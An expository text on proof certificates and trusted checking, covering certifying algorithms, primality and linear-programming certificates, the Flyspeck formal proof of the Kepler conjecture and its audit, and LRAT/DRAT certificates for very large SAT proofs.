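To prove that a configuration is reducible, Coq has to run Gonthier's reducibility program in full. For some other calculations, an outside program can find the answer and supply a certificate that takes far less work to check, so a small, slow kernel may be fast enough. Without a good certificate, the prover has to do the whole calculation itself, and its developers must again choose between a small kernel and a fast one.

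### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm *certifying* if it returns a certificate, or *witness*, with every answer. A separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct. The checker must be simple enough to trust, and there must be a short proof that an accepted witness guarantees a correct answer. Users do not need to know why a witness always exists, which is often much harder to prove. In a proof assistant, the short proof becomes the checker's soundness theorem.

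Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after a bug in LEDA, their library of graph and geometry programs. One program tested whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar graph that the program had declared non-planar, and it took them some days to find the mistake. Later versions prove a "no" by outputting a copy of one of two small graphs found inside the input, possibly with extra vertices along its edges. A short proof using Euler's formula shows that neither of these small graphs is planar. Certification makes planarity testing two to ten times slower.

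*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed checkers for ordinary programs, which return no witness. Such a checker makes random choices and may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it accepts if the program is right on every input and rejects if the program is wrong on the input being checked. According to *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008), later work in this field aimed for checkers more efficient than the best known program for the same function. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow complicated checkers but still assume the checkers are correct.

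### A greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of 13,338 and 3,145,727, the two factors in the earlier multiplication, is 13. We can easily confirm that 13 divides both, since 13,338 = 13 × 1,026 and 3,145,727 = 13 × 241,979. To rule out a larger common divisor, we use a pair of *Bézout coefficients*, here 281 and −66,273, which satisfy

281 × 3,145,727 − 66,273 × 13,338 = 13.

Any number that divides both 13,338 and 3,145,727 also divides the left side. It therefore divides 13, so it cannot be larger than 13.

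Euclid's algorithm takes ten divisions to find this answer, and an extended version finds the coefficients along the way. The checker needs two divisions and two multiplications, however large the numbers are. This is only modestly less work, but the checker also catches mistakes in the program. For example, the procedure that McConnell and colleagues printed for the coefficients leaves out a factor. For the numbers 2 and 1, it returns the coefficients 0 and −1. The checker would compute 0 × 2 − 1 × 1 = −1 instead of 1 and reject them.

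### Inequalities with no solution

Consider three inequalities:

1. x + 4y ≤ 8
2. x + y ≤ 3
3. −x − 2y ≤ −5

Any two of the three inequalities have a common solution, but all three together have none. We can prove the latter by adding the first, twice the second and three times the third. The left sides cancel and the right sides sum to 8 + 6 − 15 = −1, so a common solution would imply 0 ≤ −1.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are *Farkas multipliers*. They cannot be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. By Farkas's lemma, every finite system of such inequalities without a real solution has multipliers that prove it has none. The checker does not depend on this lemma. It needs about m × n multiplications for m inequalities in n variables. Finding the multipliers is a linear programming problem, and a single step of the standard simplex method can take about as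 much work as the entire check.

Most linear programming solvers round their numbers, which can spoil a certificate. If we divide the multipliers above by 3 and round them to four decimal places, they become 0.3333, 0.6667 and 1. The sum is then

−0.0001y ≤ −0.3335,

which is not a contradiction, because y = 3,335 satisfies it. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy for the similar problem of proving that a solution is optimal. The solver also reports which variables and constraints determine its solution, and a second program solves the corresponding equations in exact fractions. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture also uses certificates for its linear programs.

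### Prime numbers

Pocklington's theorem, from 1914, uses some of the prime factors of n − 1 to prove that n is prime. For n = 127, we have n − 1 = 126 = 2 × 3² × 7. A certificate can consist of the factors 2 and 7 and the number 3, which serves as a base for powers. The checker confirms that

- 2 × 7 = 14 divides 126 and is larger than √127, which is about 11.3;
- 3¹²⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 127;
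- neither 3⁶³ − 1 nor 3¹⁸ − 1 has a factor in common with 127, where 63 = 126/2 and 18 = 126/7.

To see why this is enough, let q be any prime factor of 127. When the powers of 3 are divided by q, the remainders repeat with a period that divides q − 1. The second check shows that this period divides 126, and the third shows that it divides neither 63 nor 18, so it must be a multiple of both 2 and 7. Then q − 1 is a multiple of 14, so q is at least 15. If 127 were composite, it would have a prime factor below 11.3, so it must be prime.

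The certificate must also show that 2 and 7 are prime, so it includes smaller certificates for such factors.

For 127, trying the possible divisors is quicker than checking a certificate. But the 44-digit prime (2¹⁴⁸ + 1)/17, which had been the largest proved prime by hand, has about 4.6 × 10²¹ possible divisors up to its square root. Repeated squaring computes the remainder of a large power with fewer than 300 multiplications.

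Grégoire, Théry and Werner (2006), in *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory*, combined these certificates with computational reflection in Coq. Their version of the theorem needs a product of known factors only around the cube root of n. A separate, untrusted C program finds the certificates. For the 44-digit prime, they compared their method with an earlier one that writes out the proof steps:

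| Method | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out proof steps | 1.2 MB | 350.63 s |
| Reflection, evaluated step by step | 0.8 KB | 338.12 s |
| Reflection with the bytecode machine | 0.8 KB | 2.77 s |

Reflection made the proof about 1,500 times smaller but barely reduced the time. Almost all of the speedup came from the faster evaluator, so evaluation speed can matter even with a certificate. A 200-digit prime took 191 seconds and had a 2 KB proof.

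Checking a certificate inside a prover can also take longer than building it outside. The C program took about 4 seconds to build certificates for the first 100,000 primes, but Coq took 24 minutes to check them. Coq had no machine integers yet, so it was multiplying numbers stored as lists of bits.

Sometimes calculating the answer directly is better than checking a certificate. For numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, the Lucas test decides primality by repeated squaring, without a certificate. Grégoire and colleagues also proved this test correct in Coq. For a prime of 969 digits, Coq took 26 hours to check the Pocklington certificate and only 4 hours to run the Lucas test. They could not produce certificates for the next two primes of this form because they could not factor enough of the numbers involved. The Lucas test took 11 hours to prove that the larger one, which has 1,332 digits, is prime.

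A short certificate can exist without anyone being able to find it. *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, a formal proof in Isabelle, shows that every prime has a short certificate in a related format. But finding one may require factoring, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

PrimeCert, a library for Lean 4, uses Pocklington certificates without `native_decide`, and its documentation includes a 60-digit example.

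### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications to compute the product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test, which needs no witness. It chooses a random vector x of zeros and ones, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and rejects C if they differ. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, which matters for neural networks because much of their computation is matrix multiplication.

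A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Take any vector x and switch its jth entry between 0 and 1. This changes the ith entry of (AB − C)x, so that entry cannot be zero for both versions of x. The possible vectors therefore form pairs in which at least one vector reveals the error, so a trial misses it with probability at most 1/2. The probability that k independent trials all miss it is at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty trials take 60 million multiplications, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability less than one in a million.

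A single failed trial proves that C is wrong, but passing twenty trials is only strong evidence that AB = C. A prover can check the theorem about the error probability, but that theorem concerns the random choice of vectors, and the vectors in a particular run may miss the error. For example, if C is wrong only in column j, every vector with a 0 in position j passes. A dishonest author could choose such vectors on purpose, so the test is convincing only if someone drew them at random after C was fixed. Testing n linearly independent vectors would prove the equality but take about 3n³ multiplications, more than computing the product.

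McConnell and colleagues give a general reason why randomized algorithms that sometimes err are hard to certify. If a deterministic checker could confirm their answers equally quickly, we could rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted. This procedure would never give a wrong answer, and its expected running time would be only a constant factor longer. If no error-free algorithm that fast is known for a problem, finding a certificate that can be checked so quickly would mean discovering one.

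### Calculations without short certificates

McConnell and colleagues show that every program with a formal correctness proof has a certifying version, which also outputs a witness and is slower by at most a constant factor. But in their construction for randomized programs, the witness is the program's text with its correctness proof, and the checker runs the program again. The checker therefore does the whole calculation, as in computational reflection.

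SAT solvers face a more fundamental limit. A solution to a Boolean formula is a short certificate, but no known format always gives short certificates for formulas without solutions. The classic format, a *resolution proof*, derives a contradiction by combining two clauses at a time. It is easy to check, but its length can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. If another format always gave short certificates that were quick to check, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most experts doubt. An LRAT certificate records the solver's deductions, so checking it can take about as long as solving the formula.

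*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) offers a way around this limit by changing what counts as a proof. Every computation has a short certificate, given either a random oracle (an idealized source of random answers) or a new complexity assumption. False statements can also have certificates, but finding one is computationally infeasible. Users of a kernel that accepted such certificates would have to trust the underlying assumption as well as the code.

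Proofs that split a problem into many cases also tend to have long certificates. McConnell and colleagues describe how other researchers certified a shortest tour through 85,900 cities. The tour is easy to write down. To show that no tour is shorter, the researchers grouped the possible tours by which connections they use, and the certificate needs a lower bound for every group.

When we bound a function by subdivision, a certificate can also save the checker from searching for a good division by listing the intervals, but the checker still has to compute a bound on each one. Suppose we want to show that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. If we bound the terms separately over the whole range, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the sum is at least −0.7, which is not enough. Dividing the range into 25 intervals of width 0.04 gives bounds that are tight enough. Between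 0.48 and 0.52, for example, x² is at least 0.2304 and −x is at least −0.52, so the sum is at least 0.0104. With six variables and 25 intervals for each, the checker would have to compute bounds on about 244 million cells.

This example also has a much shorter proof, because x² − x + 0.3 = (x − 0.5)² + 0.05 and a square is never negative. Such identities are harder to find for functions with square roots or arctangents. Without one, the prover has to compute the bound on every cell, and the time this takes depends on how fast it does arithmetic.

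## How did the Kepler conjecture proof divide its trust between provers?

Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That packing fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and three large computations. After years of work, the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally, and his team finished in August 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) is the official account.

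Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, uses two provers, whereas Gonthier's proof of the Four Color Theorem uses only Coq. HOL Light, which has a kernel of a few hundred lines and no fast evaluator, checked the text of the proof and two of the computations. Isabelle checked the remaining computation by running compiled code.

### What HOL Light proved

The formal statement represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set V of their centers, any two of which are at least 2 apart. It states that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centers within distance r of the origin is at most

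πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ gives the usual form of the conjecture. A ball has volume 4π/3 and the spherical container 4πr³/3, so the number of balls divided by r³ is the fraction of the container they fill, apart from an error at the boundary. This fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to 0 as the container grows. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explains that the team kept volumes out of the statement to make it as simple as possible.

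The text of the proof reduces the problem to one ball and its nearest neighbors. Each neighbor whose center is at distance t, between 2 and 2.52, gets the score (2.52 − t)/0.52. The score falls from 1 for a ball that touches the central one to 0 at distance 2.52. The proof must show that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the grocers' packing, every ball touches exactly 12 others, so the total is 12.

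A group of neighbors that scored more than 12 would give a graph on the sphere, with a node for each neighbor and edges between neighbors that are close together. The text shows that this graph would have to meet a long list of conditions, and Hales calls graphs that meet them *tame*. The rest of the proof relies on three computations:

- A program lists all the tame graphs.
- Linear programs show that no arrangement of balls fits any graph on the list.
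- Interval arithmetic proves nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, in at most six variables each, which other parts of the proof use.

In a single HOL Light session, the team proved the text part and checked the linear programs. The result was this theorem, in which `/\` means "and":

`|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification ==> the_kepler_conjecture`

The conjecture follows from two hypotheses: that the nonlinear inequalities hold and that the list of tame graphs is complete. The team proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions and the completeness of the list in Isabelle. No single session contains a proof of the conjecture without hypotheses.

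### Listing the tame graphs in Isabelle

*Flyspeck I*, by Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz, describes the first version of the graph computation, from 2006. That version replaced Hales's 2,200 lines of Java with 600 lines of functions in Isabelle's logic. The program starts with a polygon whose inside is unfinished. At each step it takes an unfinished face and draws a finished one inside it, in every possible way, until no unfinished faces remain.

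This process alone would never run out of graphs, so the program must discard partial graphs that cannot become tame. One condition for tameness is that the faces can carry certain weights that total less than 14,800. For each partial graph, the program computes a lower bound on this total and drops the graph if the bound reaches 14,800. Two theorems justify this. The bound never falls as the graph grows, and it never exceeds the real total for a finished tame graph. The program may keep some graphs that are not tame, but this is harmless because the linear programs have to rule out every graph on the list anyway.

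Isabelle's kernel checked the proof that the program finds every tame graph. To compare the program's output with Hales's list, Isabelle ran the functions through its code generator and accepted the result as a theorem. The 2006 version generated 23 million graphs. Enumerating them took 105 minutes, and comparing the results with the list took another 45. When Hales later revised the proof, the definition of "tame" changed, and the program had to go through about two billion graphs to confirm a list of 18,762. After some optimization, this again took a few hours.

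The formalization also uncovered a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The bug had not affected the 1998 proof, but it left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof.

HOL Light would need far longer for the same enumeration, because its kernel would have to derive every step. Hales cites experiments suggesting about 3,000 hours. The team avoided most of that time by trusting Isabelle's code generator and an ML compiler.

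### Ruling out each graph with linear programs

For each graph on the list, the distances and angles between the balls would have to satisfy a system of inequalities, most of them nonlinear. The team made these linear by replacing each nonlinear quantity with a new variable and ignoring how it depends on the others. For example, suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible. Ignoring the connection between x and y can only add solutions, so if the linear system has none, neither does the original.

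For about half of the graphs, the linear system had solutions. The team then split the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a, which allow tighter inequalities. This produced 43,078 linear programs in total.

HOL Light checked each one from its Farkas multipliers. As an earlier example showed, rounding can spoil these multipliers. Alexey Solovyev, the project's chief programmer, repaired them with the help of known bounds on the variables. Hales and colleagues give this system as an example:

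- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- 5 ≤ x ≤ 10
- 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

Take 0.704 times the first inequality, once the second, and 1.705 times −x ≤ −5. The sum is

−0.001x + 0.00032y ≤ −0.3074,

where the left side should have canceled. Adding 0.001 times x ≤ 10 and 0.00032 times −y ≤ 0 removes what is left of x and y. The result is 0 ≤ −0.2974, a contradiction.

Once the decimals are scaled by a power of ten, the kernel only has to multiply and add whole numbers to check the multipliers. It checked all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours.

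### One interval step

The nonlinear inequalities have no comparably short certificates. The prover has to bound the functions on many small boxes, as in the earlier subdivision example. The plain interval arithmetic used there would need too many boxes, so the team used a sharper bound based on Taylor's theorem.

Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Plain interval arithmetic shows only that it lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out negative values. The lower bound is too low because it subtracts the largest arctan x from the smallest x, and these occur at opposite ends of the interval.

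Now write g(x) for x − arctan x, m for the midpoint of the interval and w for half its width. By Taylor's theorem, g(x) differs from g(m) by at most

|g′(m)| · w + ½ · M · w²,

where M is a bound on |g″| over the whole interval. Here m = 1.5 and w = 0.5. The value g(1.5) is at least 0.517, g′(1.5) is at most 0.693, and M can be 0.5. The difference is therefore at most

0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.409,

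so g(x) is at least 0.517 − 0.409 = 0.108 on the whole interval. Cutting the interval in half and using plain interval arithmetic would also have worked, but it needs more evaluations of the arctangent. In six variables, halving every side of a box produces 64 smaller boxes.

Apart from the arctangent, this step takes a processor only a few instructions. In HOL Light, every operation must return a theorem. For example, the kernel derives 0.693 × 0.5 ≤ 0.347 digit by digit. A bound on arctan 1.5 takes many such operations. With six variables, the step for a single box also needs bounds on six first derivatives and 21 second derivatives.

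Solovyev and Hales describe how they reduced this work in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (2013). An ordinary program first runs the whole verification in machine arithmetic, recording where to split each box and how many digits each calculation needs. The kernel then repeats only the steps that succeeded. They also stored numbers in base 200 instead of base 2, which made multiplication about 58 times faster.

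The search program can contain mistakes without endangering the result. For example, it could misapply a shortcut. If a function rises throughout a box, the program needs to check it only at the upper end, and can skip even that if a neighboring box includes the same points. Solovyev and Hales show how this can go wrong with −x² − 1, which rises from −1 to 0 and falls from 0 to 1. A faulty program would skip the point 0 in each half because the other half includes it, so it would never check that point. The same program would accept the false claim that 1 − x² is negative from −1 to 1. HOL Light prevents this mistake because it needs a theorem about the point 0 before it can derive a theorem about either half.

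In the team's tests, formal verification was 2,000 to 4,000 times slower than a C++ program. One inequality about an angle of a tetrahedron took 8 seconds in C++ and more than four hours in HOL Light. At that stage, the team expected the full set to take more than four years on one computer. The final run, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, took about 5,000 processor-hours. It used compiled versions of HOL Light, which may account for part of the improvement. The C++ program needs about 10 hours for the same inequalities, so doing the arithmetic inside the kernel took about 500 times as much computing.

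| Part | Prover | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | HOL Light | kernel inference | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs (18,762 on the list) | Isabelle | proof of completeness, then compiled ML | a few hours |
| Linear programs (43,078) | HOL Light | kernel inference from multipliers | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities (over 23,000 pieces) | HOL Light, in many sessions | kernel inference from recorded searches | about 5,000 processor-hours |

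### Joining the sessions

The team divided the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and proved them in parallel. According to the Flyspeck project's *AnnouncingCompletion*, almost all of the work ran on 32 cores at a time, which cut the wait to about a week.

HOL Light keeps theorems only in memory, so another session cannot accept one without repeating the proof. The team therefore modified HOL Light to import theorems. The exporting session writes out the theorem with every definition, type and axiom it depends on, and saves a short fingerprint of this text, computed with the hash function MD5. The importing session accepts the theorem without proof if it finds the same fingerprint. The fingerprint must cover the definitions because two sessions might use the same name for different things.

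The team used this version only to join the pieces into the theorem `the_nonlinear_inequalities`, a step that also confirmed that no piece was missing. But readers now have to trust the import mechanism and the saved files. Two different texts are very unlikely to have the same fingerprint by accident, but anyone who could write to the disk could save the fingerprint of a statement that nobody had proved. The small kernel was so slow that the team had to split the work, which increased the amount of code that readers have to trust.

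### The hypothesis from Isabelle

The team could not import the graph result automatically. A tool for moving proofs from Isabelle to HOL Light existed, but nobody had maintained it, and HOL Light's kernel has no rule for accepting the output of a compiled program. So they translated the definitions behind the Isabelle theorem into HOL Light by hand and used the translated statement as the hypothesis `import_tame_classification`. Both provers generate the list of graphs from the same file.

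Hales and colleagues argue that this theorem, proved in one logic, is also true in the other because it concerns only finitely many cases and could in principle be written as one huge Boolean formula. This resolves the concern about different logics, but the translation could still contain a copying error.

Such an error would undermine the proof only if it made the HOL Light definition of "tame" too loose. The definition might then admit a graph that is missing from the list, which would make the hypothesis false. Since a false hypothesis implies anything, the HOL Light theorem would be no evidence for the conjecture. If the definition were too strict, the proof would still hold, because the hypothesis would still be true and HOL Light has checked that every counterexample to the conjecture leads to a graph that meets even the stricter definition.

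The team did remove another possible gap. The Isabelle formalization defines a plane graph as any graph that the drawing process can produce, and in 2006 Nipkow and colleagues said readers had to trust this definition. Hales later proved in HOL Light that the process produces all the graphs the proof needs. He found this work very unpleasant because the process came from an old Java program written without verification in mind.

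### Everything a reader has to trust

Someone who accepts the Kepler conjecture because of Flyspeck relies on

- the formal statement and the definitions it uses;
- HOL Light's kernel, the OCaml system that runs it, and the hardware;
- Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the ML compiler;
- the hand translation of the graph definitions, and the two copies of the list;
- the modified HOL Light and its saved fingerprints;
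- the final step of putting the results together, which no prover carried out.

In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams counts about 2,300 lines in HOL Light's core system, including the parts that read and display formulas, and perhaps 18,000 in Isabelle's. The graph result therefore depends on a much larger program than the rest of the proof does, even without counting the code generator.

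### Adams's audit

Mark Adams (2016) also saw a risk in the proof scripts. These are OCaml programs that run alongside the kernel, and some OCaml features let a program bypass the kernel's protection. Flyspeck had about half a million lines of scripts. Hales had divided the main text into around 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each proof, so Adams thought an auditor should consider the possibility of cheating.

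He showed how hard cheating would be to spot by changing a power from 2 to 4 in a Flyspeck lemma, which made the lemma false, and getting HOL Light to accept it. The trick relied on a harmless-looking function called `eval`, which was already in the project's files.

Adams addressed this by recording the individual inference steps and replaying them elsewhere, without running the scripts. The main text takes about 1.3 billion primitive steps, and the recording filled 159 MB. He replayed it in HOL Zero, a prover he designed for checking other people's proofs, whose logical core has about 1,250 lines. The replay took around six hours, compared with just over 30 minutes in a bare HOL Light session. Both produced the expected theorem, and HOL Zero listed no added axioms. Replaying the recording thus gave this part of Flyspeck the independent check that de Bruijn wanted.

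Adams's HOL Zero import replayed only the main text, in a version of the theorem that has all three computations as hypotheses. Hales and colleagues write that the import "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof," which is too strong for the conjecture as a whole. Adams also says his audit was not independent, because he had worked on Flyspeck himself. He estimated that a HOL Light session would need about a month to also import the roughly 600 sessions that had proved the nonlinear inequalities.

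According to Hales, at least three groups have checked every part of the proof: his own team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. In October 2014, a second run of the nonlinear inequalities at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. These reruns make it very unlikely that a hardware fault or a missing file caused an error. They are much weaker evidence against a kernel bug or a mistake in the hand translation, because either would affect every run in the same way.

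### Removing the weakest link

Hales considers the hand translation the weakest part of the project. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk wrote a program that translated the graph enumeration from Isabelle into OCaml, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions. Solovyev then built a tool that runs such definitions by kernel inference, which led to the estimate of 3,000 hours. A completed run would remove Isabelle, its code generator and the ML compiler from the trusted code.

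When Hales wrote in 2022, someone still had to check that Harrison's definitions agreed with those in the main proof. Both are in HOL Light, so its kernel could check a proof that they agree, and nobody would have to compare them by eye. The enumeration and the original run of the inequalities would together take about 8,000 processor-hours, less than the Radboud rerun took. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) describes a newer Lean proof of a different theorem, which does not recheck any part of Flyspeck.

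The modified HOL Light could become unnecessary too, if the inequalities ran fast enough for a single session. Hales thinks further optimization might let a laptop check the entire proof. The program spends most of its time on small boxes where a function is close to zero, and he suggests centering the Taylor bound there at the point where the function is largest instead of at the middle of the box. The current program also recomputes its bounds on second derivatives every time it splits a box, although it could reuse the larger box's bounds.

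## How are SAT proofs of many terabytes checked?

SAT solvers have produced proofs far larger than Flyspeck's. Their certificates can fill hundreds of terabytes, but checking each step is much simpler than checking a bound on an arctangent. The checker only has to look up clauses and see which parts of them are false, though it must do this an enormous number of times. The certificate also has to be stored, unless there is a way to check it without storing it.

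### A certificate made of clauses

A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, as in the earlier `bv_decide` example. Each clause consists of *literals*, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of its literals is true. When the values the solver has chosen for variables lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out that combination of values.

A *clausal certificate* lists the learned clauses in order and ends with the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can never be true. If each clause on the list follows from the formula and the clauses before it, the formula has no solution.

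Checkers use *reverse unit propagation* (RUP) to test whether a new clause follows from the existing ones. The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false. It then looks for a *unit* clause, in which all the literals but one are false. The remaining literal must be true, which may make other clauses unit. If the checker reaches a clause whose literals are all false, the assumption was contradictory, and the new clause follows.

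For example, we can prove that any coloring of the numbers 1 to 5 in red and blue contains a sum a + b = c with all three numbers in the same color, where a and b may be equal. In the usual file format, `3` can stand for "3 is red" and `-3` for "3 is blue". Each sum gives two clauses:

| Sum | At least one is red | At least one is blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | clause 1: `1 2` | clause 2: `-1 -2` |
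| 2 + 2 = 4 | clause 3: `2 4` | clause 4: `-2 -4` |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | clause 5: `1 3 4` | clause 6: `-1 -3 -4` |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | clause 7: `1 4 5` | clause 8: `-1 -4 -5` |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | clause 9: `2 3 5` | clause 10: `-2 -3 -5` |

The sum 1 + 2 = 3 adds nothing, because 1 and 2 already have different colors. A complete LRAT certificate has three lines:

`11 -1 0 2 3 6 8 9 0`
`11 d 2 3 6 8 9 0`
`12 0 11 1 4 5 7 10 0`

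The first line adds clause 11, the single literal `-1`, or "1 is blue". The numbers between the two zeros are the *hints*, which list the clauses to use, in order. The checker assumes that 1 is red. Clause 2 then makes 2 blue, clause 3 makes 4 red, clause 6 makes 3 blue and clause 8 makes 5 blue. Clause 9 requires 2, 3 or 5 to be red, but all three are blue. This contradiction proves that 1 is blue.

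The line with a `d` saves memory by deleting five clauses that the certificate no longer uses. Deletion needs no justification because removing a clause cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable.

The last line adds the empty clause, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 11 makes 1 blue, clause 1 makes 2 red, clause 4 makes 4 blue, clause 5 makes 3 red and clause 7 makes 5 red. Clause 10 then fails because 2, 3 and 5 are all red, so the formula has no solution.

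### Steps that do not follow from the formula

Solvers also add some clauses that do not follow from the formula. In a coloring problem like this one, swapping red and blue turns any solution into another, so a solver may fix the number 1 as red. This excludes half of the solutions, but if the problem has a solution, it has one where 1 is red.

LRAT justifies such clauses with a *RAT* step, short for resolution asymmetric tautology. The certificate specifies a literal *l* from the new clause C. For each existing clause D that contains the negation of *l*, the checker uses RUP to confirm that at least one literal of C, or one other literal of D, must be true. If a solution of the old formula makes C false, every such D must therefore have another true literal. We can then make *l* true without breaking any clause, which gives a solution in which C is true.

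Swapping two colors changes many variables, but a RAT step changes only one, so certificates express a swap as many RAT steps with extra variables.

### From DRAT to LRAT

The older format, DRAT, gives only the clauses. Without its deletion line, the certificate above would read `-1 0` and then `0`, and the checker would have to find clauses 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9 on its own. This is easy with ten clauses, but a single step of a real certificate may involve thousands of unit clauses. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), finding them is the most time-consuming part of checking. Fast checkers keep an index that limits the search, but the index makes them more complicated.

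LRAT's hints mean the checker doesn't have to search. *GRIT*, a slightly older format, already had hints but could not express RAT steps. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that a checker without search is small enough to verify.

DRAT's designers wanted to make certificates easy for solvers to write, so a separate C program, DRAT-trim, finds the hints and outputs an LRAT certificate. Like the solver, DRAT-trim is not part of the trusted code. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that it might even turn an incorrect certificate into a correct one.

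In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe a proof that DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds. An early verified checker took about a week, and their LRAT checker took less than three seconds. Both were written in the ACL2 prover. Hints explain only part of this improvement, since the early checker also stored its data in slow lists and could not delete clauses. Later versions of the LRAT checker used the same kind of hints, but better data structures and reading the file in pieces cut the time on a 5.6 GB proof from 5,342 seconds to 260. DRAT-trim needed about 20 minutes to produce the hints for this proof.

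Newer solvers can avoid the conversion by writing LRAT directly, as the widely used CaDiCaL does. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) cites work in which checking CaDiCaL's certificates took less time than solving.

### Splitting a problem into cubes

For very hard problems, researchers use *cube-and-conquer*. One solver splits the problem into many cases, and another solves each case. A case fixes the values of some variables, and the list of fixed literals is called a *cube*. The cases are independent, so thousands of processors can work on them at once.

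The coloring problem above could be split into three cubes: 1 is red; 1 is blue and 2 is red; and 1 is blue and 2 is blue. Each cube needs a certificate that the formula has no solution in that case. A separate certificate must show that the cubes form a *cover*, meaning that every assignment belongs to at least one of them.

The cover certificate is another refutation. Negating each cube gives a clause that excludes it, here `-1`, `1 -2` and `1 2`. An assignment that satisfied all three clauses would belong to none of the cubes, so the cubes form a cover exactly when the clauses have no solution. Checking this takes two steps, because the last two clauses give `1`, which then contradicts `-1`. Without the third cube, the remaining clauses would be satisfied by the missing case, where both numbers are blue.

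Before we can join the pieces into one certificate, we have to add the negated cube to each clause that the solver learned under that cube, because the clause may depend on the cube's assumptions. The extended clause means "either this cube is false, or the original clause holds".

### Pythagorean triples: almost 200 terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) answered whether the positive integers can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. The paper found that such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

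The number 7,825 fails because it belongs to two triples:

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825².

In every valid coloring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one color and 625 and 7,800 have the other, so no color is left for 7,825. Proving this took a huge computation. A valid coloring up to 7,824 takes about a second to check, but the DRAT certificate that none exists up to 7,825 fills almost 200 terabytes.

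The problem needed a million cubes, which the splitting program divided again into billions of smaller ones. The solvers used about 35,000 CPU-hours, or two days on 800 cores. Heule, Kullmann and Marek had expected to need about 300,000 CPU-hours with the standard rules for choosing where to split.

The same million cubes show why a cover certificate is necessary. Valid colorings exist for the numbers up to 7,824, but only one cube has a solution. If a program had omitted that cube, correct certificates for the other 999,999 would have seemed to prove that no valid coloring exists.

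Checking the certificates took another 16,000 CPU-hours with an unverified checker. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) then repeated the work with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. Solving the cubes again took 508 CPU-days, converting the certificates to GRIT took 871, and checking them took 2,608. The hints in the GRIT format increased the size of the certificates from 175 to 389 terabytes. Checking the cover took 12 minutes.

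GRIT could not express the RAT steps that the team had used to simplify the formula before splitting it, so this part of the proof was still missing. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked it in LRAT with a Coq checker, which took less than nine minutes.

### Schur number five: over two petabytes

The *Schur number* for a given number of colors is the largest n for which we can color the numbers 1 to n without a sum a + b = c in one color. The coloring example above shows that it is 4 for two colors. Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that it is 160 for five colors.

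This problem took 10,330,615 cubes and a little over 14 CPU-years, which came to less than three days on a cluster. The certificates fill 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT. Producing them took 20.5 CPU-years, and certifying them with a checker verified in ACL2 took another 15.6, a little more than 36 CPU-years in all. The proof has three parts:

- 35 megabytes of steps justify treating the five colors as interchangeable.
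- A certificate for each cube shows that it has no solution. These make up nearly all of the proof.
- A 3 GB certificate shows that the cubes form a cover. They come from a tree of two-way splits, so each step can merge two neighboring cubes, and the number of steps is one less than the number of cubes.

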